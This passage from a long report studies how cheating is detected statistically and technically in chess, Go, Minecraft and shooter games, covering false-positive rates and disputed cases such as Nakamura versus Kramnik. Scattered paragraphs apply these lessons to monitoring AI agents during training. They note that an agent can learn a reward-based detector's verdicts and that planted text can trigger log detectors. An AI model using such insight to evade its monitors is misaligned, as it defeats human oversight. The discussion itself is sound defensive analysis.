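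Chess.com could publish an error rate without revealing the factors its detector uses. The September *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports that more than 400 players take part in each Titled Tuesday, all of them now on camera. Because of the cameras, if an outside auditor ran the statistical detector on those games, most flags would probably be false. If the detector flagged no one in 50 events with 400 players each, the auditor could be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below about 1 in 6,700 performances. The confidence would be somewhat lower in practice because many of the same players return each week. The rate would also apply only to titled players, and most of the accounts that Chess.com closes belong to untitled players, so the auditor would need supervised games from them too.

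## Disputed accusations and how they were resolved

Chess sites decide most cases in private, so outsiders rarely see the evidence behind an account closure. Independent experts have examined the statistics in a few public disputes, some of which ended in a ruling or an admission.

### Nakamura's 46 games

In November 2023, Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in a run of 46 Chess.com games with three minutes per player. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, questioned the streak on his blog. According to *Professor Finds Nakamura’s Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*, Kramnik called for further investigation of how probable such a streak was, but did not explicitly accuse Nakamura of cheating. He later presented a table in which Nakamura's results in the streak corresponded to a rating of 3627, far above his online rating of about 3300. Nakamura replied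 that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500.

Turk and Polson report that Chess.com's fair-play team generated nearly two thousand reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. The company's chief executive also asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, for an independent analysis, and supplied the data. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, first estimated the chance of each result in each game. Using 293,047 games by seven top players, he fitted White's expected score as

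1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + 18)/381)),

where d is White's rating lead and the 18 accounts for the advantage of moving first. A second formula gave the chance of a draw, which is about 12% between equal players and falls as the gap widens. The chance of a win is the expected score minus half the chance of a draw.

For the 46 disputed games, the model predicts 40.4 points, or 0.878 per game. With a rating gap of that size, about 6.5% of games are drawn, so Nakamura's chance of winning each game was about 0.846. If every game had these average odds, the chance of winning all 46, or winning 45 and drawing one, would be

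0.846^46 + 46 × 0.846^45 × 0.065 ≈ 0.002,

or about 1 in 480. Rosenthal used the odds for each individual game and got 1 in 521.

Multiplying the chances together assumes that one result does not affect the next. Rosenthal tested this by subtracting the expected score from each of Nakamura's results and found almost no correlation between successive games. If wins did tend to follow wins, long streaks would be more likely.

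A 1-in-521 event is not surprising for someone who plays as much as Nakamura. He played 57,421 games on the site between January 2014 and July 2024, enough for 1,248 separate blocks of 46. If each block had the same chance of producing such a streak, the probability of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/521)^1248 ≈ 91%.

This figure is rough because some opponents were much weaker than others and a streak can begin in one block and end in the next. Rosenthal therefore simulated all 57,421 games 10,000 times, using the players' real ratings. He counted any run with no losses and at most one draw as a streak.

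By this measure, the disputed streak was the eleventh least likely of Nakamura's streaks of at least 25 games. The least likely, 41 games ending in March 2020, had a probability of 1 in 6,943, but 45% of the simulations produced one at least as unlikely. The result least favourable to Nakamura was his four streaks with probabilities of 1 in 2,437 or lower, which happened in 12.3% of simulations. The longest streaks were often the least remarkable. For example, he had a 12.8% chance of completing a 121-game streak in 2018, because his opponents' ratings averaged only 1579.

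Kramnik objected that Rosenthal had mixed games with different time limits, and that Nakamura's own games had helped to set the baseline. Rosenthal repeated the simulation with three-minute games only. The probability of the disputed streak rose to 1 in 231, making it the sixth least likely of Nakamura's streaks. In 94.5% of simulations, the sixth least likely streak was at least as unlikely, so Nakamura's record was less streaky than most of the simulated ones. Leaving his games out of the baseline barely changed the formula for the expected score.

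Rosenthal's analysis shows that these streaks are normal for a player with Nakamura's rating. It can't test whether he earned that rating honestly. That would require an analysis of the moves, which Regan later carried out for FIDE.

### The streak and Bayes' rule

Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, asked how likely Nakamura was to be innocent, given the streak. They argued that Kramnik had committed the prosecutor's fallacy by treating an improbable streak as if it made innocence equally improbable. From a rating gap of 366 points, they calculated a winning chance of 0.8916 per game. The chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

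46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286,

or about 1 in 35. For the base rate, they used a remark by the former world champion Viswanathan Anand that about 1 in 10,000 online players cheats. They also assumed that a cheater would be certain to produce the streak. The odds of innocence are then 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, a probability of 99.65%. With prior odds of 500 to 1, the probability falls to 93.5%.

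Their figure for the streak is about 15 times Rosenthal's, mainly because they treat the expected score as the chance of winning, although part of that score comes from draws. They also allow the one game Nakamura didn't win to be a loss. The table shows how much the answer depends on this figure and on the base rate. The last column uses the lower of Regan's two estimates for online players in general, 1 cheater in 100. Maharaj and colleagues argue that cheating is rarer among top players because they have reputations to lose.

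| Evidence, and its probability for an honest player | Probability of innocence at prior odds of 10,000 to 1 | 500 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disputed streak, Maharaj and colleagues: 1 in 35 | 99.7% | 93.5% | 74% |
| The disputed streak, Rosenthal: 1 in 521 | 95% | 49% | 16% |
| The four rarest streaks of the whole record, Rosenthal: 12.3% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 92% |

The second row uses a better estimate of the streak's probability, but its results are the most misleading. At 99 to 1, they make Nakamura look guilty because the calculation treats the 46 games as the only ones he had played. The third row corrects this by using his whole record.

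Maharaj and colleagues reject that correction. They say Nakamura's complaint about cherry-picking violates the likelihood principle, under which the reason for stopping data collection does not affect what the data mean. But Nakamura's objection was correct. Kramnik selected the 46 games from a record of thousands rather than stopping data collection after 46, and the games he left out are evidence too.

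Every row still overstates the case against him, because a cheater would not be certain to produce such results.

### FIDE's ruling on Kramnik

Kramnik then published statistics about many other players. On 17 May 2024, he posted a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays", a play on Titled Tuesday, and added the word "Enjoy". He also published figures on the Czech grandmaster David Navara and repeatedly questioned the online play of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular streamer, who denied cheating. World Chess reports that Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29.

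FIDE's Management Board and its Fair Play Commission both filed complaints against Kramnik late that year. A three-member chamber of the federation's ethics commission combined the complaints and ruled on 3 July 2026. The ruling, *Case no. 12/2025*, summarises an expert review by Regan, David Smerdon and the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, which also drew on Rosenthal's work. The Fair Play Commission had identified winning streaks, game accuracy and performance ratings as the main statistics in Kramnik's posts.

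The experts agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. Regan and Sonas examined Kramnik's criticisms of Rosenthal and rejected them. Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks normal too. All three considered accuracy figures and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct. Regan also analysed Nakamura's and Naroditsky's games in Titled Tuesday and found no evidence of cheating.

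The complaints described serious harm to the players. Navara wrote that the accusations disturbed his sleep and concentration and caused panic attacks, and that he had suicidal thoughts in June 2024. His rating fell by 68 points. Such a drop can make a false accusation look true, because an accuser may think the player has stopped using an engine. Friends of Naroditsky said that the allegations deeply distressed him and that he became preoccupied with proving his innocence. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death for context and did not imply that the accusations had caused it.

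Kramnik denied accusing anyone. He said he had published accurate statistics as preliminary findings, asked for investigations that never happened, and offered FIDE his cooperation. He called "Cheating Tuesdays" a joke about the event in general and said he was not responsible for how others interpreted his posts. He also said that the experts had misdescribed his method, which looks for "overperforming streaks" rather than winning streaks, and that Regan was biased against him. He said he was defending himself against insults, including from Naroditsky. He said he had never accused Navara of cheating and that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress.

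The chamber did not decide whether Kramnik's method works. He had not fully disclosed it, and he refused to answer the Fair Play Commission's questions because he disputed its authority. The experts could therefore examine only fragments of the method, and the chamber considered this too little to prove it unreliable.

All three members nevertheless found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found him guilty on six other charges, including psychological abuse, unjustified accusations, and reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating. The majority reasoned that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results could count as an accusation even if Kramnik never said outright that they had cheated. They dismissed three charges, including one of causing reputational harm.

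The chamber banned Kramnik for two years from FIDE competitions and from roles such as arbiter, coach or organiser. It suspended the second year on condition that he commit no further breach during a three-year probation. He must also do 12 months of unpaid service for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000.

The chairman, Khaled Arfa, supported the bullying verdict and the sanction but dissented on five of the other guilty findings. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that Kramnik intended to prompt investigations rather than to harm anyone. He also thought that other leading players' public complaints gave Kramnik acceptable grounds for suspicion. Arfa said that because the experts had seen only part of the method, their report could not show that those grounds were unsound.

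Arfa was right that nobody had refuted the full method, but an accuser needs good evidence before naming someone. An undisclosed method with no measured false-positive rate does not provide that evidence, even if it later turns out to work. General complaints about cheating in an event are also weak evidence about any one player. The chamber noted that people who run other detection systems, including Regan, do not use them to publish figures about named individuals.

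Kramnik called the verdict unlawful. RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) reports that he appealed within FIDE and to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026. In September, he announced a lawsuit in Lausanne seeking about $675,000 in damages from FIDE.

### Hans Niemann's online and in-person games

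In September 2022, Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann said publicly that he had cheated in some online games when he was 12 and 16, but never in person. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

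In October 2022, Chess.com published a 72-page report on Hans Niemann. The company concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games up to 2020, some of them in events with prize money. Niemann disputed its account and sued the company. Chess.com also called his rise in face-to-face chess unusually fast, but said it had no direct evidence of cheating in those games. Kenneth Regan tested about two years of Niemann's recent face-to-face games and found his results normal.

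These findings are compatible because they concern different games. A player cheating at home needs only a second window on a computer, but one in a tournament hall must get a device or signals past the arbiters. Regan's rough base rates of cheating in the two settings differ by a factor of about a hundred.

Online cheating is still relevant to how likely someone is to cheat in person. Suppose it makes a player 100 times as likely to do so, raising the probability from 0.02% to 2%. If a test that catches 60% of cheaters then finds nothing, the probability drops to 0.8%. So a history of online cheating is a good reason to test a player's in-person games, but it can't replace a positive result. A normal result also can't rule out very occasional help, as Regan acknowledged.

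Others used weaker tools to look for evidence that Niemann had cheated. In one widely shared video, the presenter claimed that Niemann had played several games with 100% "engine correlation". The figure came from a ChessBase feature that collects analyses from many users' computers and can count a move as a match if any of several engines recommended it. Each move has more chances to match when users run more engines on a game, so a much-discussed player's score can rise after the games are over as more people analyze them.

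A judge dismissed the lawsuit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com reinstated Niemann and stood by its report, including the statement that it had found no determinative evidence of cheating in person. Carlsen said he accepted this statement. In December 2023, FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. Arfa cited this case in his dissent and compared Kramnik's statistics with Carlsen's withdrawal, which had led others to speculate about cheating. The comparison is weak because Carlsen withdrew once after losing to one opponent, while Kramnik published figures on many players for two years.

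### Carlo Metta and similarity to a Go engine

In 2018, Carlo Metta, an Italian Go player, won an online game in a European team championship. Officials found that 98% of his moves between move 50 and move 150 were among the top three choices of Leela, a Go engine. The league found him guilty of using an engine, largely because of this figure. He appealed, and the appeal body reversed the decision because the evidence was insufficient.

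Metta made about 50 moves in that part of the game, so 98% means roughly 49 matches. Whether this is suspicious depends on how often an honest player of his strength would choose one of the three moves:

| Honest chance of a match per move | Chance of at least 49 matches in 50 moves |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 in 5,200 |
| 90% | about 1 in 30 |

Both rates are plausible for some games. Go has long sequences in which almost any strong player would find the next move, and counting any of Leela's top three choices makes a match even more likely. The officials could not tell which row applied without a model of how difficult each position was, like the one Regan uses in chess. The result could also have changed if they had counted only Leela's first choice or looked at another part of the game. Since they had not fixed these choices beforehand, even 1 in 5,200 would have overstated the evidence.

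### Dream's luck in Minecraft

A similar suspicion proved correct in Minecraft, which speedrunners compete to finish as fast as possible. Runners need two items whose supply depends on chance: ender pearls, from trading gold with creatures called piglins, and blaze rods, from killing creatures called blazes. In October 2020, other players noticed that a well-known runner called Dream was getting both items unusually often in his livestreams. They suspected that he had altered the game's probabilities, which would be tampering rather than forbidden help. No single lucky trade or kill could prove this, because each was also possible in the unaltered game.

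The volunteer moderators who verify Minecraft records counted the results of six livestreams:

| Event | Attempts | Chance in the game's code | Expected successes | Actual successes | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade yields pearls | 262 | 4.7% | 12.4 | 42 | 8.6 |
| Blaze drops a rod | 305 | 50% | 152.5 | 211 | 6.7 |

Both scores are far above the threshold of 5 that Regan proposes for chess cases with no other evidence. The baseline was also much better than any in chess, because anyone could read the probabilities for honest play from the game's code. A runner's skill does not affect those probabilities, so the comparison avoids the problem of underrated juniors, who play better than their ratings predict.

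The moderators had chosen Dream, these streams and these two items because the results looked odd, so they had to correct for selection. In their report, published in December 2020, they allowed for other runners, other sets of streams and other kinds of luck that might have attracted attention. They also allowed for the fact that runners stop once they have enough of an item, so they tend to stop just after a success. After these corrections, the moderators put the odds of such luck at 1 in 7.5 trillion.

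A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. By chance alone, the pearl results would occur about once in 177 billion attempts. If an accuser could have picked any of 1,000 runners, any of 10 kinds of luck, and any of the 66 ways to choose consecutive streams from a series of eleven, there were 660,000 possible tests. Even after multiplying by this number, the probability is only about 1 in 270,000, without counting the blaze rods.

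Dream denied cheating and hired an anonymous astrophysicist, who criticised the moderators' corrections and put the odds closer to 1 in 10 million. This was far less extreme than the moderators' figure, but still strong evidence that something was wrong with the game. The moderators removed his run from the leaderboard. In May 2021, Dream admitted that he had been using a modified version of the game that changed the probabilities. He said the modification was meant for his videos and that he had not realised it was active. The moderators could tell from the statistics that the odds had changed, but not whether he knew.

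### Caught with a phone

Igors Rausis, a Latvian-Czech grandmaster, raised suspicion by improving at an age when most players decline. His rating climbed from around 2500 to almost 2700 over about six years, and at 58 he was one of the oldest players near the world's top 50. He usually played much weaker opponents and rarely dropped points to them. In July 2019, someone photographed him using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a round of an open tournament in Strasbourg. He admitted using the phone during a game. FIDE later banned him for six years and revoked his grandmaster title.

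Yuri Garrett, then the secretary of FIDE's Fair Play Commission, said that the commission had been following a player for months because of Regan's statistical findings. Officials used the statistics to decide whom to watch, but the phone was the evidence that settled the case against Rausis. His fast rise in rating was not proof by itself. Niemann's critics also pointed to an unusually fast rise, but tests of his in-person moves found nothing abnormal.

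Physical evidence also decided a more recent case, so nobody needed to estimate how well an honest player of the same rating would have played. According to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025), players at the 2024 Spanish Team Championship became suspicious of the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko because he repeatedly left the board for the same toilet cubicle. Officials later found mobile phones and linked them to him. The organisers excluded him, and FIDE's ethics commission found him guilty. In 2025, FIDE announced that the appeal chamber had unanimously confirmed his guilt and increased the penalty to a three-year ban. The commission also took away his grandmaster title.

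### Why some suspicions held up

Almost all of these accusations began with someone doing surprisingly well, so a surprising result is not enough to tell the correct suspicions from the others. The quality of the baseline for honest play matters more. Minecraft's code contained the exact probabilities for an honest player, and Rosenthal could estimate Nakamura's from almost 300,000 games. Metta's accusers had no reliable figure for an honest player, so they could not interpret a 98% match rate.

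Statistical evidence is also stronger when the accuser chose the statistic before seeing the results. Few accusers do, but the moderators in Dream's case could still correct for this by estimating how many other tests they might have run, because the runners, streams and items were easy to count. Nobody could make that correction for Kramnik's method without knowing which players, periods and measures he had considered. A phone found in a toilet cubicle needs no such correction, because its value as evidence doesn't depend on how anyone selected the games.

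AI developers can meet these conditions more easily than chess officials can. They can fix a detector's threshold before a training run, measure its false-positive rate on runs known to be honest, and search the logs for direct evidence of a violation, like the phone in the Rausis case. If the logs contain no such evidence, a high score is still a good reason to inspect an agent more closely, as it was with Rausis.

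## Anti-cheat systems in shooters: measured errors and the contest with cheat makers

Companies that run online shooting games collect both kinds of evidence that decided the chess disputes. Some of their software searches a player's computer for forbidden programs, much as an arbiter looks for a phone. Other software analyzes how a player aims and moves, as Regan analyzes chess moves. These companies also face an industry that profits from defeating their detectors, a problem chess officials mostly don't have.

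### Client-side and server-side detection

The two main cheats on the market are aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, which show opponents behind walls. Most commercial products include both. They are closer to forbidden help than to tampering, because an honest player could have fired the same shots.

Client-side detectors run on the player's own computer. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study from the universities of Birmingham and Warwick, describes the main techniques. The software compares the game's files with known originals, checks whether another program has inserted code into the game, and scans running programs for known cheats. It may also record the serial numbers of the computer's parts, so that a banned player can't return just by opening a new account. A client-side detector can catch a cheater who plays badly, because it doesn't rely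 on the player's results. But it can miss a new cheat that matches nothing on its list, and it may not detect a device outside the computer.

The main weakness of client-side detection is that the cheater controls the computer. A cheat with more privileges than the detector can hide from it. Many companies therefore run their detectors in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they can inspect other programs. Riot's detector for Valorant loads when the computer starts and keeps running even if nobody opens the game. Players objected to this because of privacy and security concerns.

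Server-side detectors run on the game company's machines and use the record of each match. Cheaters can't alter that record, and any aiming advantage they gain should appear in it. But the server receives only the player's actions. If a player hits an opponent the moment the opponent appears, the cause could be a wallhack, a good guess or a teammate's warning. Server-side detection therefore has the same statistical problems as chess detection.

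AI developers usually own the computer the agent works on, so they can avoid much of this uncertainty by reading the agent's commands, as Palisade's researchers did.

### VACnet and its human jurors

Valve, the company behind Counter-Strike, described its server-side detector VACnet at a conference in 2018. According to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, VACnet records how a player's aim changes from half a second before each shot to a quarter of a second after it, along with details such as the weapon, the distance and whether the shot hit. It uses a sequence of 140 shots to estimate how likely a human juror would be to convict the player.

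The jurors were players who watched replays of suspicious matches. VACnet learned from their verdicts and sent them suspects to review. As in chess, players were poor judges of whether their opponents were cheating. The jurors convicted only 15–30% of the players reported by other players, compared with 80–95% of those VACnet submitted.

The conviction rate is the share of submitted players whom jurors found guilty, so it does not measure the share of cheaters that a detector catches. If 1,000 cheaters are playing, a detector that submits 900 of them and 100 honest players has a conviction rate of 90%. A detector that submits nine cheaters and one honest player has the same rate but misses 991 cheaters.

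Valve also used the jurors' verdicts both to train VACnet and to evaluate it. If jurors tended to mistake a certain style of honest play for cheating, VACnet would learn to submit players with that style, and the jurors would convict them. The high conviction rate shows that VACnet could predict the verdicts. Checking whether the verdicts were right would require separate evidence, such as cases involving players whom Valve knew to be honest.

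### HAWK's errors on real matches

*Identify As A Human Does* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller error counts for HAWK, a detector for the same game, Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. The data came from a gaming platform's replays of 5,950 matches, with 56,041 players, 5,537 of whom the platform had labelled as cheaters. That is almost one cheater per match, probably because of how the platform selected the matches, so the data can't be used to estimate how common cheating is.

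HAWK has three parts, each of which imitates something human reviewers do. The first follows a player's actions over time, and the second examines 28 statistics, such as reaction time. The third compares combat performance with signs of experience, such as skilful use of grenades, because a player who shoots like an expert but otherwise plays like a beginner looks suspicious.

In the test data, HAWK caught 642 of 884 aimbot users, a detection rate of 73%. It also flagged 2,326 of 8,163 players labelled honest, a false-positive rate of 28%. For wallhacks, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 25%. The operator can choose a different balance between the two errors, as the aimbot results show:

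| Priority when setting HAWK | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flagged players who were cheaters, in the test data | The same share if 1% of players cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall accuracy | 35% | 3.4% | 53% | 9% |
| Balance of correct flags and missed cheaters | 62% | 15% | 31% | 4% |
| Main published setting | 73% | 28% | 22% | 2.5% |
| Detection of at least 90% during tuning | 89% | 64% | 13% | 1.4% |

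The last column is calculated using Bayes' rule. A flag at any of these settings could not justify a ban without other evidence, and Zhang and colleagues intend human staff to make the final decision about players HAWK flags. Even so, the main setting would give staff a heavy workload, because it would send them a third of all the players in the test.

Some of the false positives were actually cheaters. When the platform updated its list of bans 65 days later, it had banned 97 of the 2,326 supposedly honest players whom HAWK had flagged for aimbots. Experts also reviewed 60 false positives chosen at random from another part of the data and accused 12 of the players of using aimbots or wallhacks. The platform confirmed all 12 cases and banned the players. Correcting for both findings would still leave a false-positive rate of roughly a fifth to a quarter.

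The later bans also provide a rare estimate of how well a detector catches cheaters that an older system missed. During those 65 days, the platform added 233 cheaters from the aimbot test data to its list. HAWK had flagged 42% of them, compared with 73% of those the platform had caught at first. For wallhacks, the figures were 50% and 85%. A detection rate measured on cheaters already caught can therefore be much higher than the rate for those who were missed. An AI developer who tests a new detector only on violations that an old one found could overestimate its detection rate in the same way.

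### BotScreen and players who check each other

*BotScreen* (Choi, Ko and Cha, 2023) proposes a client-side detector that detects cheating from players' behaviour. Each player's computer monitors the aim of nearby opponents and reports to the server, so the company's machines don't have to do the analysis. Valve, by contrast, needed about 1,700 processors running constantly to check 600,000 matches a day.

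BotScreen runs in a protected area of the processor, which is meant to prevent cheaters from altering the detector or its reports. It learns only from normal play and flags aiming movements that differ from that play. It therefore needs no training data from known cheaters, but it could also flag an honest player with an unusual aim.

The researchers hired 14 members of a gaming clan and recorded 93,044 of their actions, with and without an aimbot. They asked them to make the aimbot look as human as possible. BotScreen detected aimbot use with 97.64% accuracy, 9% better than the next-best method. Accuracy reflects both missed cheating and false flags, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate.

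These players knew they were in a study, and all of them used the same freely available aimbot. As in the staged chess tournament described earlier, the labels are reliable, but the cheaters may differ from players who pay for cheats and risk losing an account. The method also depends on a hardware feature that Intel began dropping from its processors in 2021.

### XGuardian and a misleading error rate

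Three of HAWK's developers later built a detector for Counter-Strike 2, described in *XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026). It calculates the speed, acceleration and changes in direction of a player's aim, using only the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view for about a second and a half around each kill. The data cover 5,486 players on the platform 5EPlay, including 350 cheaters, whose labels the platform checked by hand.

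The paper reports up to 90.7% recall (detection rate) with a false-positive rate of 4.1%, but neither figure has its usual meaning. The researchers averaged each measure over cheaters and honest players in proportion to their numbers, which makes recall identical to overall accuracy. About 94% of the players were honest, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have a recall of about 94%. The reported false-positive rate is one minus the averaged precision, the share of a detector's verdicts that are correct.

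The usual rates follow from the reported accuracy and precision and the number of cheaters in each test set. The researchers divided the data into thirds and ran six tests, using different thirds for training, tuning and testing. Here are three of the six:

| Test | Reported recall | Reported false-positive rate | Implied detection rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90.7% | 4.1% | 93% | 9% |
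| Main | 88.9% | 6.2% | 75% | 10% |
| Worst | 88.2% | 10.1% | 30% | 8% |

XGuardian's implied averages over all six tests are a 78% detection rate and an 11% false-positive rate. The reported recall hardly changes between tests, even though XGuardian caught more than 90% of cheaters in one test and fewer than a third in another. In the main test, only about 35% of the players it flagged were cheaters.

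5EPlay says its existing anti-cheat system has a detection rate of 47.5% and a false-positive rate of 10.1%. If 5EPlay calculated those rates in the usual way, XGuardian catches more cheaters than the existing system but flags honest players about as often. Zhang and colleagues say XGuardian also reduces false positives, but their comparison relies on the misleading figure.

XGuardian also caught 18 of the 22 cheaters found to resemble honest players, meaning that their average on at least one measure of aim was within 10% of the honest average. This is weak evidence that the detector can resist evasion, because none of the 22 matched honest players on two measures at once, and none had tried to fool XGuardian, which was not in use when they played.

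A mediocre player who uses a cheat to imitate a strong one gains a great deal, and may not look inhuman in any single match. The HAWK and XGuardian papers both argue that a cheater who evades detection by playing exactly like an honest person gains nothing, but this is true only when the honest person has the same ability as the cheater. The occasional engine users in the chess simulations relied on the same gap between what is humanly possible and what they could do themselves.

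### False bans caused by software

Client-side detectors can wrongly flag players for reasons unrelated to how they play. Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat* describes two cases involving VAC, Valve's older system for finding forbidden programs. In the first, VAC banned more than 12,000 players of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 because the Steam store had updated one of the game's files after the game had loaded it, and VAC flagged the mismatch as cheating. Valve lifted the bans and gave each player two copies of another game.

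In 2023, VAC banned Counter-Strike 2 players who turned on Anti-Lag+, a feature of AMD's graphics software that reduces the delay between a player's input and its effect on screen. The feature attached to the game's code, as many cheats do. It also led to bans in Apex Legends, which uses a different anti-cheat system. AMD temporarily disabled the feature, and both games' developers reversed the bans.

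In another mass error, an Apex Legends update on 18 November 2026 wrongly banned about 1,000 players (Kicevski, 2026, *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error*). The game's developer, Respawn, switched off the faulty check and had reversed every ban by the next day. Separately, the system that bans computers had wrongly flagged certain devices, which made it harder to restore the accounts of players whom cheaters had hacked.

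An outsider can also cause false bans deliberately. In October 2024, Call of Duty's publisher, Activision, announced that it had fixed a flaw in its anti-cheat system, Ricochet. PC Gamer reported that Ricochet searched for specific text associated with cheats, and that a hacker called Vizor had found a way to make it detect that text on innocent players' computers. Activision's statement, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Threat actor says ‘thousands’ of Call of Duty players banned* (2024), said that the flaw had affected "a small number of legitimate player accounts" and that the company had restored them all. In GamesRadar's *Call of Duty hacker says "I had my fun"*, Vizor claims to have had thousands of players banned, but nobody outside the company can check either claim.

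A detector that searches an AI agent's logs for suspicious words could have the same weakness. The words might come from a web page or file that the agent only read, and someone could plant them there.

These false positives can come in bursts. A detector may ban no innocent players for months and then ban a thousand in a day because of one update. Regan's tests on millions of artificial players show how often chance alone produces a high score, but a similar test of an anti-cheat system can't predict how it will handle software that doesn't exist yet. Companies can limit the damage by first running each new check without bans, and by pausing bans if the number of flags suddenly jumps.

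### Skill mistaken for cheating

Behavioural detectors are more likely to flag the best players. In September 2026, Ricochet banned the professional player FormaL during a test of a new Call of Duty game. FormaL's team, OpTic, complained that the ban was "for playing too well". *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban* (Parreno, 2026) reports that Activision quickly lifted the ban and blamed an unusual overlap between separate detections. The company said it had fixed the problem and was still adjusting its thresholds.

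Activision did not say what the overlapping detections were, so skill may not have been the cause. If it was, several measures could have flagged the same exceptional ability, because an excellent honest player has the fast reactions and accurate shots that are also signs of an aimbot.

XGuardian's false positives also included experienced players. In one study, four former reviewers each judged six cases, two of which involved experienced players whom XGuardian had wrongly flagged. The reviewers were right in 23 of 24 decisions. In the other, a reviewer who was not shown XGuardian's explanation convicted one of the experienced players. Human review can therefore correct many of these errors, but eight decisions about honest players are too few to measure how often it fails.

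Human reviewers also make errors. yasimas (2026), in *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪*, reports that a well-known streamer was permanently banned from the shooter WARDOGS after reporting a cheater. The game combines AI detection with human review, and a human moderator had confused the streamer with the cheater. The developer quickly reversed the ban. GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026) says that Activision also reviews its automated bans.

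Wrongful bans caused by software errors are usually easier to correct than those caused by mistaking skill for cheating. Players banned because of a software error have something in common, such as a graphics driver, and once the company identifies it, all the bans can be lifted together. A skilled player who is wrongly flagged can cite only their own record, which is what looked suspicious. They can also be flagged again after the ban ends, because they will be just as skilled.

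The public cases are probably not typical of either kind, because large groups of victims and celebrities attract attention. Parreno asks whether an ordinary player would have had a ban lifted as quickly as FormaL did. Vizor told reporters that the flaw could have stayed hidden for years if the victims had all been unknown players.

### Delayed bans and secrecy

VAC flags an account at once but usually waits a few days to a week before banning it. If it banned players immediately, cheat makers could change one feature at a time, see what triggered the ban, and learn which versions were safe to sell. Banning accounts in waves makes it harder for them to tell which match or change was responsible. Valve also keeps secret the list of programs VAC looks for, for the same reason that Chess.com hides its methods.

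A cheat maker who tests 20 versions of a cheat one after another needs less than a day if each verdict takes an hour, but 20 weeks if each takes a week. Somebody with 20 accounts could test them all in the same week, so delay works best when accounts are expensive to replace. Overwatch 2, for example, requires a new phone number for each account, and banning a computer's hardware makes replacement even more expensive.

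BotScreen makes a similar argument about machine-learning detectors, that an attacker must see a detector's verdicts on many examples to learn its limits. The system therefore keeps its model in the protected part of the processor and encrypts the reports it sends to the server. In contrast, a detector in an agent's reward exposes its verdicts to the agent, because training uses them to change the agent's behaviour.

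When bans are delayed, honest players keep meeting the cheater. On the platform that supplied HAWK's data, bans took an average of 5.9 days for aimbots and 4.5 days for wallhacks. HAWK analyses a match in about four minutes, but bans would take longer because staff would still have to review the players it flags. Counter-Strike 2's VAC Live feature, by contrast, cancels a match as soon as it detects a cheater. This protects the other players but lets the cheater see exactly when the detector reacted.

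Companies delay some bans for commercial reasons. Zhang and colleagues write that staff sometimes tolerate cheaters who bring in money, and that in paid games they may wait to ban them until the refund period has passed. When complaints increase, the company may carry out a mass ban. A sudden rise in bans can therefore reflect a business decision rather than a rise in cheating.

### Retraining and the move to hardware

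A behavioural detector can lose accuracy as cheats change. After Valve introduced VACnet to a new two-against-two mode, jurors convicted 99% of its suspects for a while. John McDonald, a Valve programmer who worked on VACnet, said this was because cheaters didn't know it was being used there. After Valve retrained VACnet to recognise a new cheat, conviction rates were also close to 100% for a short time, until cheaters adapted.

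Retraining a detector to catch a new cheat depends on someone else noticing the cheat first. Valve kept player reports alongside VACnet partly for this reason, because jurors who learned to recognise a new kind of cheating supplied examples VACnet could learn from. HAWK's design also adds confirmed cheaters to its training data. But if both the detector and the reviewers miss a cheater, that player stays labelled as honest, and retraining on that label teaches the detector to classify the undetected cheating as normal play.

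HAWK's developers tested whether it would stay accurate as cheats changed by dividing 16 days of aimbot data by date. The platform carried out a mass ban during that time, and cheat makers usually release updates within days of one, yet HAWK's performance varied only slightly. This suggests that HAWK doesn't depend on the details of one version of a cheat. But HAWK wasn't banning anyone, so cheat makers were reacting to the platform's detectors and had no reason to evade HAWK. The test therefore can't show how long HAWK would stay accurate if it were in use.

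Cheat makers can also evade client-side detectors. Some cheats run on separate hardware, so the player's computer may contain no forbidden program. Others read the screen image instead of the game's memory. Companies have responded by checking for suspicious devices and analysing behaviour. In November 2026, Respawn said that its improved detection of controller cheats covered every mode and platform of Apex Legends. A server can still analyse the aim of a player who uses cheating hardware, but it has to infer cheating from behaviour, and that inference is uncertain.

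### Prices and downtime as a measure of defence

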